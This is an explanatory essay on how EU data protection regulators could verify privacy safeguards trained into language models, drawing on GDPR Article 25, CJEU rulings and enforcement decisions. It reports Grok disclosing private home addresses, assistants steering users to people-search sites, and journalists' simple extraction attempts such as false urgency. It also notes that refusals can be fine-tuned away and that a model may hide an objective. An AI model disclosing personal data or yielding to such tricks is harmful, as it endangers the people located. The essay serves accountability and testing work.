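# Can regulators verify safety properties that were trained into a model?

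## What a trained-in safeguard is and what has to be proved

AI developers have two ways to keep a model from doing harm. They can train it to behave safely, for instance by refusing to help with a crime or give out someone's personal data. They can also put protections around it, such as a program that scans each answer and blocks dangerous ones. A developer who relies on training makes a claim about the model itself, and regulators who enforce data protection and AI law have to decide how strong that claim is as evidence of compliance.

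A hypothetical company offers a chat assistant. Under the EU's AI Act, it is a provider, the body that develops a model or system and places it on the market. The company tells a regulator that it has trained the assistant to refuse requests for private people's home addresses, and it reports 3,000 test requests with no disclosure. Real companies make similar claims. OpenAI (2025) writes in an August privacy overview that it trains its models to reject requests for private or sensitive personal information, even when the data are available online. The overview doesn't give a failure rate, model version or test conditions, so a reader cannot tell what evidence would count against the claim.

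### How training produces a refusal

A language model is a very large formula. Software splits the user's text into short pieces called tokens, and the formula computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The formula contains billions of numbers, called weights, that stay the same from one request to the next and determine how the model responds.

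A model's weights start out as random values, and training adjusts them. The training software takes a passage of real text, hides the next token, and checks the probability *p* that the model gives to that token. It computes an error, usually −log *p*, which is large when *p* is low. Then it changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After trillions of such steps, the weights encode grammar, many facts and, sometimes, a person's address that appeared in the text.

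Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour. To train a model to refuse requests for private addresses, for example, a provider can collect such requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and train the model on these pairs. Providers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a human or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

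Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to refuse a request. Suppose a model refused a certain request 5% of the time before fine-tuning and refuses it 99.95% of the time afterwards, which means it still fails to refuse 0.05% of the time. The refusal rate may be quite different for the same request in another language or at the end of a long conversation, because the training examples covered only some wordings and the model has to generalise to the rest.

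In ordinary software, a programmer can write the rule "if the answer contains a street address, block it." An inspector can read that line and work out what it does to an input that nobody has tried. A model's weights contain no such line, and the numbers that produce a trained-in refusal also help to produce recipes and translations. Even the provider knows little more about the refusal than what it trained for and what it saw in tests.

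A written policy does not prove that a model will follow it. In the October version of its published behaviour rules, OpenAI (2025) warns of execution errors, where the assistant understands a task but carries it out wrongly, such as by spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person. Some models do use a written policy when they answer. In the system card for its o1 models, the safety document published with the release, OpenAI (2024) describes models that can reason about its safety policies before responding. An inspector can read such a policy, but whether the model applies it to a given request still depends on the weights.

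### Trained-in and external safeguards

A *trained-in safeguard* is a safety property that training put into the model's weights. An *external safeguard* is a protection outside the weights. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a neighbour's address. If the assistant has only a trained-in safeguard, the model's most probable response by far is a refusal. If it has only an external one, the model may well write out the address, but a separate program detects it and replaces the draft with an error message. Other external safeguards could act earlier, such as blocking the assistant's search tool from people-search websites or limiting who may open an account.

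External safeguards can also be hard to interpret, since a filter may itself be a trained model, like the safety classifiers listed in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. But an inspector can test the filter separately on a thousand addresses, switch it off to see what changes, and check the logs for when it intervened. A refusal trained into the weights can't be switched off in this way. Its advantage is that anyone who downloads the weights gets the refusal but not the provider's filters, though they can then remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

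If the provider got its 3,000 clean results by testing the finished product, an output filter may have blocked addresses that the model generated. The results would then be decent evidence about the product but poor evidence about the training.

### The by-design duty and the burden of showing compliance

European law required built-in data protection before chat assistants existed. Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places the duty on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put data protection principles into effect, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and the risks to people. Article 25(2)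 adds protection by default, including a requirement that closely fits the home-address case. Default settings must not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes.

Data protection by design came from engineering. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* traces it to the cryptographic tools that David Chaum devised in the early 1980s for anonymous messages and payments. It traces the phrase "privacy by design", in this sense, to 1998 and the co-founder of a Canadian company that later registered it as a trademark. Ann Cavoukian, then privacy commissioner of Ontario, popularized it in 2009 with a set of seven principles. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023) credits Cavoukian with the concept itself and dates it to the 1990s. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already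 mentioned design-stage measures, but only for security.

During the reform that led to the GDPR, the national data protection authorities, which enforce it, wanted the duty of data protection by design to bind the designers and producers of technology as well as controllers. That proposal did not survive, as Dewitte recounts. With AI, the company that trained a safeguard and the company that must answer for its use can be different. A hospital that builds a service on another company's model may be the controller and have no view of the training. The German consumer federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband has taken up the old proposal in its paper *Digital Omnibus*, which asks that manufacturers be accountable for data protection by design. The paper responds to a package of GDPR amendments that is not yet law. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*,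 reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed on a position and that talks could start once the European Parliament had one too.

Authorities have enforced Article 25, though critics find it too vague to enforce. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 decisions that mention it. Dewitte quotes the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who considers the wording so loose that the provision is meaningless.

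The accountability principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires proof, which a duty to act carefully would not do by itself. Under Article 5(2), the controller must comply with the data protection principles and must "be able to demonstrate compliance". Article 24(1) applies the same requirement to the measures the controller takes. In Greece, the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle* puts this strongly, giving the controller the task of proving compliance at any time. *Accountability*, a guidance page from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, is milder. It says that demonstrating compliance in practice means documenting practices and choices.

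Article 25 of the GDPR requires measures that implement data protection principles "in an effective manner", and documentation alone cannot establish that a trained measure does so. An inspector can check an encrypted database against the controller's records of the encryption, but a provider's records of fine-tuning a model to refuse describe only an attempt. The original proposal for the GDPR would have had independent internal or external auditors verify that measures were effective, but Parliament dropped this at first reading, as Dewitte notes. The law therefore places the burden of proof on the controller without prescribing a method, and what would count as proof depends on what the controller or its supplier has claimed.

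### Four kinds of claim

"Our model does not give out private addresses" could mean at least four things, and different facts would refute each of them.

| Kind of claim | In the home-address case | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate claim: a failure occurs less often than a stated rate under stated conditions | In ordinary use, fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for a private person's home address succeed | A fair sample of such requests in which clearly more than 1 in 1,000 succeed |
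| Resistance claim: a property holds against stated kinds of attack | The assistant still refuses when the user invents an excuse or switches language | One invented excuse, or one switch of language, that gets an address out |
| Absence claim: something is not in the model at all | The weights contain no private person's home address | One such address that the model reproduces without web access and without a hint in the request |
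| Process claim: the developer trained the model in a stated way | The provider removed home addresses from the training data and then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 refusals | Training records that show addresses left in the data, or a released model that skipped the fine-tuning |

A single failure does not disprove a claim about a failure rate, but many failures can, even in a small sample. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré reported a test of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. The testers entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with requests as bare as a name and the word "address". Grok returned a correct and current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for seven, and it refused outright once. If the true rate of current addresses had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting ten or more in 33 independent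 tries would have been about 1 in 10²².

However, the test did not refute any claim by xAI, because xAI had not claimed that Grok would block such requests. Harrison Dupré found that Grok's model card promised filters against certain classes of harmful requests but did not list requests for personal information among them. The terms of service did forbid users to violate a person's privacy, but that rule covers what users may do, not how the model behaves.

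Claims that a safeguard resists attack are easier to disprove, because an attacker needs to find only one wording that works and can then reuse it. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) tried a few simple attacks while asking several assistants for his own phone number. He told Grok that it was a matter of life and death, and he told Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that Matt Novak had given him the number and he had forgotten it. Both refused. A single success would have disproved resistance, but two failed attacks by a journalist are only weak evidence for it.

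An absence claim, such as the claim that a model's weights contain no addresses, can be true even if the model gives addresses out. Grok seems to have looked its addresses up online. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the testers' screenshots attributed at least some of them to a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data. Removing every address from Grok's weights would not have prevented these lookups. A model can also refuse every request for addresses while its weights still contain them, so a record of refusals cannot establish absence. Similarly, good behaviour cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because one would see good behaviour either way.

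Process claims describe how a model was made. In its GPT-5 system card, for example, OpenAI says that it filters its training data to reduce the personal information in it. Outsiders have little to check this against. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, in which a research centre at Stanford University grades the company's disclosures about its o3 and o4-mini models, gives OpenAI 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. Even a true process claim doesn't establish how the model behaves, because a provider can run the fine-tuning exactly as described and get a model that still leaks personal information.

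### From a slogan to a checkable claim

The claim "Our model protects privacy" belongs to none of the four kinds. The provider has to make a series of choices to turn it into something a regulator can check, and the real tests show how much each choice matters.

A safety claim has to define the property, including whether former addresses and work addresses count. Novak got an old address from ChatGPT, which came from a PDF of a records request he had filed in 2016. Four of Grok's answers contained correct work addresses, and in a dozen cases it gave details of people other than the one the testers had asked about. There is a good case for counting those dozen, because a stranger may still turn up at an address listed under the wrong name. The definition also has to cover indirect help. Sherman asked four assistants "can you provide me with someone's home address?" and all four refused. When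 he then asked where else he might find one, Google's Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described the category, and listed ten such companies when he asked for them. That exchange would disprove a claim that these two assistants don't help people locate someone, but not a claim that they don't disclose addresses.

Sherman's opening question also named nobody, so the assistants had no address to give. The invented provider's 3,000 requests could have the same fault, because a perfect score was guaranteed if its staff made up the names. The claim therefore has to specify that the requests are about real people, which languages they are in, and whether web search and the output filter are on. It also has to specify the users, because a stalker who spends an evening trying to get an address is a different test from a curious neighbour who asks once.

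The provider also has to state the failure rate it is prepared to defend. No finite number of tests can show that the rate is zero. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, an assistant that receives 200,000 such requests a month could give away almost 200 addresses and stay within the limit. Whether that is tolerable is a judgement about harm, which the provider should have to make openly.

Last, the claim must specify a model version and a time period. In December 2025 Grok gave out addresses and ChatGPT declined to. Five months later ChatGPT gave Novak an old address and phone number, while Grok would not give him the number. The people, requests and model versions all differed, so these results don't show that the two models swapped behavior. Sherman did record the versions he tested (GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, among others), so others can at least repeat his test on the same models. A result can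 become outdated even if the weights are fixed, because an assistant with web search may begin to disclose an address on the day a new site publishes it.

With these choices made, the provider's claim might read:

> Version 2.1 of the assistant, with web search on and the output filter off, discloses the current or former home address of a living private person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. Each request names a real person and comes from an ordinary account holder who writes in English, French or German and uses no trick to get round the refusal. The claim holds for six months from release, or until the provider changes the weights if that is sooner.

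This is a rate claim, and it covers only the trained-in safeguard because the filter is off. To cover determined attackers, the provider would need a separate resistance claim that states which tricks and how many attempts it covers. "Private person" still needs a definition, and journalists like Novak will be hard cases under any definition.

### Three questions for the regulator

People tend to confuse three questions: whether the property is real, whether the evidence for it is legally sufficient, and whether the company met its duty of care. Under Article 25, that duty means taking the measures that were appropriate given the risks, the cost and the state of the art. A regulator can often answer the questions about evidence and care without finding out whether the property is real.

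Dewitte recounts *I v. Finland*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008, before the GDPR. A woman was receiving treatment for HIV at the hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's register logged only the five most recent consultations. She could not prove any unlawful access, so the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. The European court found against Finland anyway, because the state had failed to secure practical and effective protection against unauthorised access. The register's design made it impossible to establish whether the colleagues had read the file, and this was part of what was wrong with it.

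Authorities that apply Article 25 differ on how far to take this. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that some hesitate to find a breach after an isolated incident, while others step in before any harm, or even before processing begins. Other public bodies start from the harm. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the Grok disclosures as harm that has already happened, a classification that did not depend on how xAI had trained the model.

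For the invented provider, the answers could combine in several ways. If all 3,000 requests used made-up names, the regulator can reject the evidence after reading the file, even though the model may be perfectly safe. If the tests were thorough and a user later extracts one address with a new trick, any claim that the model resists such tricks is false, but the provider may still have met its duty. If the provider never tested anything, its model may still, by luck, never leak. The safety property would then be real, but the provider would have no evidence of it and a poor defence.

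## What data protection authorities accept as evidence of protection by design

European regulators expect a company to show that its measures work, so a provider that has never tested its safeguard has a poor defence. Their criteria for proof are spread across a set of guidelines, a judgment of the EU's highest court, and several years of decisions about databases, web forms and a lost USB stick. Hardly any of this material concerns language models, but most of the reasoning applies to them.

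### The measure must have an effect

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (October 2020), effectiveness is central to data protection by design, and each measure should produce the results the controller intended. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Irish and Norwegian authorities have both relied on them.

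Article 25 does not prescribe any particular measure. A controller may choose anything from advanced technology to basic staff training, so nothing rules out fine-tuning a model to refuse. The controller must document the measure and be able to demonstrate its effect. The EDPB says it can do so with key performance indicators, which may be numbers (the percentage of false positives or false negatives, a fall in complaints) or judgements such as expert assessments. It can instead explain why it considered the measure effective.

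The address-refusing assistant fits the first option easily. A false negative is a request for a private address that the assistant answers, and a false positive is a harmless request that it refuses, such as one for the address of a town hall. The hypothetical provider's assistant disclosed no addresses in 3,000 requests, so its false-negative rate in that sample was zero. However, the controller chooses its own indicator, and the guidelines do not specify the sample size, who should run the test or what rate is good enough, so a company could choose an easy test and report an excellent rate.

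The second option suits measures whose effect a person can work out from the design. If a controller's software deletes every record after 30 days, the controller can explain why a thief who breaks in later won't find older ones. When a refusal is trained into a model, the provider can explain why it chose fine-tuning and which misuse it had in mind, but nobody can work out from the weights whether the model will refuse the next wording of a request. So the provider probably has to support its reasoning with measurements. Likewise, in the EDPB's own example of an AI system, an insurance company trains a model to help assess customers' risk, tests it for reliability and discrimination during development and again before release, and keeps reviewing its results in use.

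Controllers must also keep up with the state of the art, and a measure that once gave adequate protection may stop doing so. If someone publishes a new way to talk assistants out of refusing, the provider's safeguard could become inadequate even though the model's weights haven't changed. Controllers may consider cost when they choose between measures, but the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason to go without an effective one. The Italian authority took the same view when Bologna's airport argued that encrypting whistleblowers' data would be too expensive. It fined the airport €40,000, as Michelakaki and Barros Vale report.

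### What a leak proves

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's systems and that personal data from them were online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, identified as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) which side had to prove whether the agency's security was adequate.

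In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the CJEU held that a leak caused by outsiders does not by itself prove that the controller's security measures were inappropriate. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the ruling as the first specifically on those requirements. The GDPR requires controllers to manage the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. It also requires them to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if any breach proved the opposite.

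But the controller bears the burden of proof, even when a victim sues for damages. When VB sued, the agency therefore had to show that its security was appropriate, and it could not escape liability merely by pointing out that criminals had caused the damage. The CJEU reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that the security was inadequate.

A judge who reviews the measures must first identify the risks of a breach, with their likelihood and severity, and then check whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The judge must examine what the measures consist of, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had, not just how the controller intended to comply. A file that contains only a refusal policy and a description of the fine-tuning would be weak evidence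 because it doesn't show what effect the measures had in practice.

The Bulgarian court had also asked whether an expert's report was a "necessary and sufficient" means of proof. The CJEU said that a report is not always necessary or sufficient. It may be superfluous if the judge already has better evidence, such as a recent review by an independent public authority. A judge also may not conclude automatically from a favourable report that the measures were appropriate. If the invented provider hired outside specialists to attack its assistant and they failed, their report would be useful evidence, but someone would still have to ask what they tried and for how long.

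*VB* concerned Articles 24 and 32, which cover the controller's general responsibility and the security of processing, so applying it to Article 25 requires an inference. The inference looks sound because Article 25 lists the same factors as Article 32, and the Court derived the burden of proof partly from the accountability principle in Article 5(2), which covers all the data protection principles. On this reading, if a user extracted one address with an elaborate trick, that would not prove that the provider had breached its by-design duty. The provider would still have to show what it had done about such tricks and how well it had worked. A provider whose assistant gives an address to anyone who types in a name has a much weaker claim to this leniency, because the user did not have to get around any safeguard.

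### What authorities leave open

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, published a study of Article 25 by Michelakaki and Barros Vale in May 2023. They analysed the 82 decisions by data protection authorities and 10 court rulings that they judged most important among those they had found. The study includes nothing released after March 2023, so it does not cover later appeals.

Most authorities are reluctant to say which measure would have been appropriate. Exceptions include the Irish authority's suggestions in a case about Facebook's search tools and the Polish authority's advice on two-factor login in its case against the retailer Morele.net. More often, an authority describes only what the controller lacked. This is understandable, since the law leaves the choice of measure to the controller and what suffices for one company may not suffice for another, but it leaves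 companies guessing. Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, calls the attempt to substantiate data protection by design "particularly precarious", partly because the legislator used such broad wording. A provider that wants to know whether 3,000 test requests are enough won't find a number in these decisions.

Authorities also disagree on whether an organization can breach Article 25 before it has harmed anyone or even processed any data. In Belgium, the federal finance ministry put tax documents in an online library that people could enter only with a Microsoft account, and Microsoft's privacy policy required them to accept tracking for advertising. The complainants had never logged in. The Belgian authority decided that it could not protect them individually because their data had not been processed, but that it could still apply Article 25 to the ministry. Michelakaki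 and Barros Vale group the Irish and Spanish authorities with the Belgian one. The Irish authority ruled against Airbnb for demanding a copy of a user's identity document, even though the user had refused and proved his identity another way.

They contrast these decisions with Austrian and Finnish ones. In the Finnish case, a housing company asked its clients for health data, and the authority issued only a warning because the company had not collected any. There are too few cases on either side to establish a settled doctrine, but the difference matters for trained-in safeguards. Under the Belgian approach, an authority could act against an assistant that fails its tests before it discloses anyone's address. With no incident to investigate, the case would depend entirely on the quality of the tests.

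### Risk assessments and impact assessments

The EDPB allows controllers to use standards and lists of best practice, but they must still assess the risks of their own processing case by case and verify that the measures work against those risks. A Polish waste management company's measures fell short during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a list of addresses of people in quarantine reached people who should not have had it. In its risk assessment, the company had identified theft or removal of data by staff as a threat, and it had responded with procedures, confidentiality agreements, training, alarms and encryption.

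Michelakaki and Barros Vale recount that the Polish authority considered these measures too general because they did not deal with an authorised employee leaving a printed list on a desk or photographing it. The authority found a breach of Article 25(1), reprimanded the company and ordered it to inform the people on the list.

An AI provider could easily make the same mistake. Its risk assessment might name "malicious users" as a threat and list a refusal policy and terms of service as the response. In a specific assessment, the provider would describe, for instance, a violent former partner who knows the victim's full name and the town she moved to, and who can ask as often as he likes with web search on. The provider would also identify which of the 3,000 test requests imitate him. If none do, it has identified a risk but has no evidence that its safeguards address it.

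Article 35 of the GDPR requires a fuller written analysis, the data protection impact assessment, for processing that is likely to create a high risk. A Finnish company tracked its employees' vehicles by GPS during working hours without carrying one out. The Finnish authority held that such systematic monitoring required an assessment. It also concluded that the company had not taken sufficient measures to make the processing fair and to be able to demonstrate that it was. It found a breach of Article 25 and fined the company €16,000.

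However, an impact assessment is mostly a prediction, because the controller writes it before the processing starts. It can show that the controller considered home addresses in time and had a reason for choosing its safeguard, but tests are needed to establish whether the model reliably refuses.

### Regular tests

A probation officer at the District Court in Zgierz, Poland, lost an unencrypted USB stick holding data on 400 people on probation. The court had trained its staff and told them which technical measures to apply. The Polish authority decided that training and instructions were not enough, because employees cannot take over the controller's duties. It said the court should have encrypted the data. It also objected to the court's ad hoc security tests, because only regular tests could verify that the measures were effective. As Michelakaki and Barros Vale report, the authority found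 a breach of Article 25(1) and fined the court 10,000 złoty, about €2,150.

Regular tests are preferable because a company that tests on a schedule can't wait for a convenient moment, and a series of results shows whether a safeguard is getting weaker. If the invented provider ran its 3,000 requests once, shortly before a regulator's visit, it would be in roughly the position of the Zgierz court. It would do better to repeat the test for every new version of the model, and about once a month in between if web search is on, and to label each result with the date and version number.

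General precautions don't make up for missing tests. At the Warsaw University of Technology, an intruder used a lecturer's login to access the personal data of students, applicants and staff. The university had antivirus software, installed updates regularly and monitored its logs, but it had never formally assessed or tested how well its admissions software would withstand an attack from the internet. The Polish authority fined it about €9,900 for breaching Article 25(1) and other provisions.

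Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Finnish publisher Otavamedia had an email channel for requests to see or erase personal data, but a technical error left some requests unanswered during a seven-month period. The Finnish authority fined the company €85,000, because such a channel has to work at all times and regular checks would have revealed the fault.

The decision most relevant to AI providers may be one about a software update. In 2018 the Irish Credit Bureau, which reported on borrowers' creditworthiness, changed its code to make its data more accurate. A fault in the change corrupted 15,120 loan records for two months. The bureau detected the error itself, fixed it and informed the people affected. The Irish authority still fined it €90,000 under Article 25(1), and held that it should have had, among other things, a comprehensive documented process for managing changes.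 AI providers change their models often, and further training that improves an assistant in one respect could weaken its refusals. A provider that cannot show what it retested after an update would have trouble arguing that its case differs from the bureau's.

### Audits of suppliers

Fortum Marketing and Sales Polska, an energy company, used a contractor called PIKA to process customer data. PIKA did not secure the data properly, and outsiders copied the records of 137,314 customers. The Polish authority still held Fortum in breach of Article 25(1). According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the authority objected that Fortum had not audited or inspected PIKA and had not supervised any stage of PIKA's introduction of a new system. The authority believed Fortum had put efficiency ahead of security.

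A controller also has to give its contractors clear instructions. The Italian authority fined the city of Rome €800,000 over parking meters that collected licence plate numbers. The city had not told the companies handling the data how or for how long to process it, and had not defined their role in a written agreement.

Both cases involved *processors*, companies that handle personal data on a controller's behalf. A hospital that builds a service on another company's language model may be in a harder position than Fortum was. If the AI company only supplies the model, it may count as a producer of software, and the GDPR encourages but does not require producers to build in data protection. The hospital then has only the audit rights it negotiated.

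The EDPB tries to solve this through advice on purchasing. It recommends that controllers require producers to demonstrate how their products support compliance, for example with performance indicators, and advises against choosing producers whose systems do not support it. A controller that uses off-the-shelf software should also assess the software's risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the purpose. The hospital could follow some of this advice on its own by turning off web search and trying a few hundred address requests. That would be a reasonable check of behaviour, but it would provide no evidence about the training. If the supplier's contract gives no right to see the test records, the hospital cannot put them in its file.

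### Certification

Under Article 25(3), a controller can use an approved certification as part of its evidence of compliance. A certification body or scheme owner draws up the criteria, and a data protection authority or the EDPB approves them. Authorities must take the certificate into account, but the controller remains responsible for monitoring and improving its processing.

The courts treat certificates in much the same way. In *VB*, the CJEU noted that controllers may rely on approved codes of conduct and certification to show compliance with Articles 24 and 32. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports that the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had counted them among the factors a judge may consider. No published decision on Article 25 appears to have depended on whether the controller held a certificate.

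A certificate would be useful evidence of a trained-in safeguard only if its criteria included tests of the model's behaviour. The certificate covers a processing operation, and the assessment considers the design process, the governance and the measures themselves. An assessor could therefore approve the fine-tuning paperwork without querying the model. The certificate may also become outdated if a new version of the model is released long before the next assessment. Other standards are less useful for showing legal compliance. Michelakaki and Barros Vale mention ISO 31700, a 2023 international standard with 30 requirements for privacy by design in consumer products, and note that a company can conform to it without complying with the GDPR.

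### Decisions that clear the controller

All these decisions describe missing evidence. A provider would learn most from a decision in which an authority examined a safeguard under Article 25, found it sufficient and listed the evidence in the file, but such decisions are hard to find. The closest recent case concerns TikTok's age checks for keeping out children under 13.

The Irish authority led the investigation and sent a draft decision to its counterparts in September 2022, according to the law firm Noerr. In the draft, it proposed to find that the age checks complied with Article 25, as the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* records. The Italian authority objected. Under the GDPR's procedure for cross-border cases, one unresolved objection is enough to send a dispute to the EDPB, as the IAPP's *Key points of the Irish DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok*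 explains.

In August 2023 the Board expressed serious doubts about TikTok's age checks. EFDPO's *Following EDPB Decision, TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children* gives the Board's reasons: children could easily get round the age gate, and TikTok did not apply its later checks systematically enough. But the Board did not find a breach of Article 25(1), because it concluded that it had too little information, particularly on the state of the art, to decide whether TikTok had complied during the period under investigation. The Irish authority had to amend its draft decision accordingly. It fined TikTok €345 million, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, but for other infringements.

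The Board therefore neither cleared nor condemned the age checks, even though TikTok had the duty to demonstrate compliance. It may have thought that an authority needs positive grounds to declare a breach, even if the company has not shown that it complied. The missing information also concerned the state of the art, meaning the age checks available on the market at the time, which an authority can investigate as well as a company can. An AI provider could end up in the same position. Much of the knowledge about how to train reliable refusals stays inside a few companies, so a regulator may doubt a safeguard but have nothing to compare it with.

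The recruitment agency Michael Page lost a favourable assessment in the same way before TikTok did. It had asked a Dutch woman for identification before it would answer her request to see her data. The Spanish authority at first considered this a legitimate precaution, but the Portuguese and Berlin authorities objected that a company may ask for more information only if the person's identity is in dispute. The Spanish authority re-examined the case and concluded that her identity was not in dispute, since she had written from the email address linked to her account. It found a breach of Article 25(1) and fined the agency €300,000, as Michelakaki and Barros Vale recount. A provider that operates across the EU therefore has to satisfy other authorities as well as its lead authority.

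Controllers have sometimes won in court on grounds that reveal little about what evidence authorities accept. A Brussels court, for example, annulled a €5,000 fine on a Belgian mayor for sending campaign emails to a citizen who had once complained about litter. It held that the fine was disproportionate and that the authority had not justified it properly.

Authorities do publish some favourable outcomes under other articles. EDPB's *Final One Stop Shop Decisions*, a register of cross-border case results, includes a Luxembourg decision from August 2025 with the outcome "No violation". That case was about the general principles and the legal basis for processing. A French case from May 2025, EDPB's *Decision No 3488* (2025), was about security and ended with "No sanction", which does not necessarily mean that the company had complied.

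The published record is skewed toward failures. Authorities often open an investigation because of a complaint or a leak, and the cases of Fortum, the Zgierz court, the Warsaw university and the quarantine list all involved data that had already got out. A company whose safeguards worked may never come to an authority's attention. If it does and satisfies the authority early, the authority may not need to write a long decision, and the company has little reason to publish its file. Researchers then pick out the striking cases. There are plenty under Article 25, which is the basis for some of the highest GDPR fines, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *New FPF Report*.

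An authority's decisions can help a provider find gaps in its file, but they can't establish that the file is complete. Suppose 1,000 organisations test their security only occasionally, and ten of them have a leak. The authority will write ten decisions criticising occasional testing and none about the other 990 organisations. The criticism may be fair, but the decisions can't show how much regular testing would have reduced the risk, or whether it would have satisfied the authority.

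It would help if authorities published more decisions that found compliance. The Board has started doing this for security with a digest of cross-border cases. According to the announcement (EDPB, 2024), the digest includes measures that authorities found appropriate as well as those they did not. A similar digest for Article 25 would give providers examples of documentation that authorities accepted.

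## Where claims about design failed

Unlike many companies that lost Article 25 cases, Meta and TikTok defended themselves at length. They described teams, tools, limits and expert opinions, and the Irish authority had to determine whether any of it had protected anyone. Most of the measures were settings and screens that an inspector can read or click through, so they were easier to judge than a refusal trained into a model. Two American cases do concern trained models, but they were even easier to judge, for reasons that won't always apply.

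### Rate limits on Facebook's contact search

Facebook and Messenger let users find friends by uploading their phone's address book. The software checked which numbers belonged to existing users and returned their names. In April 2021, journalists reported that a dataset with details of about 533 million Facebook users was online.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd* (2022), scrapers (people who collect data from websites automatically) generated batches of possible phone numbers from more than 100 countries and submitted them to the contact tool as if they were an address book. For every number that belonged to a user, they got back a name and an account ID, which led them to whatever that user had posted publicly.

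Facebook had one setting for who could see a phone number on a user's profile and another for who could find the profile by searching for the number. The search setting allowed everyone by default. If a user hid her number on her profile but left the search setting alone, a stranger who guessed the number could still learn whose it was.

Meta argued that it had balanced protection against usefulness, and that scrapers abuse features ordinary users want. It pointed to its rate limits, which cap how many lookups someone can make in a given time and which it had tightened in 2018 and 2019. It also said it had set up a team to combat data misuse, used "red teams" that play the attacker, and followed normal industry practice. It argued that everything in the dataset except the phone numbers was already public, and submitted a report by a cybersecurity consultant who thought such data would be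 of little use for serious fraud.

A rate limit applies to each account, so a scraper can get around it by opening many accounts. If the limit were 1,000 lookups a day, 1,000 fake accounts could check a million numbers a day. Meta found evidence of this kind of scraping in March 2018. In August 2019 it identified scrapers who were using Messenger and staying under the limits. Meta says that by September 2019 it had changed the features so that nobody could look up a specific person by phone number. That change removed the cause, but it came about 18 months after Meta first saw the problem.

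The Data Protection Commission took into account that Meta had clearly identified mass scraping before and during the period under investigation. It also looked at how the features worked. They were meant for finding acquaintances, but strangers could enter random numbers, and the default setting made those numbers more likely to produce a match.

One piece of Meta's evidence resembles the invented provider's 3,000 clean tests. Meta wanted to show that the data came from Facebook's phone lookup, so it checked a random sample of 2,000 accounts in the dataset. All of them had at some point let everyone search for them by phone number. This is good evidence about the records that matched a Facebook account, but Meta sampled only from those. The Data Protection Commission pointed out that other records matched no Facebook account and that some of them might have belonged to Instagram users, so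 it kept Instagram's contact tool in the investigation.

Several of Meta's submissions also named the wrong Messenger feature. The company disclosed this, mostly in footnotes, after it had seen the preliminary draft decision, and the authority had to ask for corrected versions.

The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022) records breaches of Article 25(1) and Article 25(2), a reprimand, an order to fix the processing, and fines of €265 million, of which €150 million was for the Article 25(1) breach. The other European authorities agreed with the decision. The authority had examined the design itself and what Meta knew about its weaknesses, rather than simply inferring bad design from a leak, an inference the CJEU ruled out a year later in C-340/21.

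### Instagram's measures for child users

On Instagram, anyone aged 13 or over could switch to a business account, which offered free statistics about followers. Until September 2019, users who switched had to display an email address or phone number. These contact details also appeared in the source code of profile pages, which any web browser can show. The Data Protection Commission's *In the matter of Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* (2022) recounts how security researcher David Stier examined more than 18,000 public profiles of people who seemed to live in the EU. He found over 1,000 phone numbers and over 4,000 email addresses in the code, and gave Facebook a list of 22 affected users who appeared to be under 18.

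The investigation covered this publication of children's contact details and the practice of making children's accounts public by default. Meta claimed it had built a safe platform. It listed tools for blocking and reporting people, a parents' guide, automated systems against abuse, and hundreds of employees working on teenagers' safety. It also described work with more than 400 organisations, including one that passes reports of child exploitation to the police.

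The authority accepted that much of this existed and commended some of it. But it judged each measure by its effect on the two practices under investigation, and most had little to do with either. The partnerships mainly helped at "the point of crisis", when someone might already have harmed a child. They did little to stop a stranger from phoning a 13-year-old whose number was on her profile.

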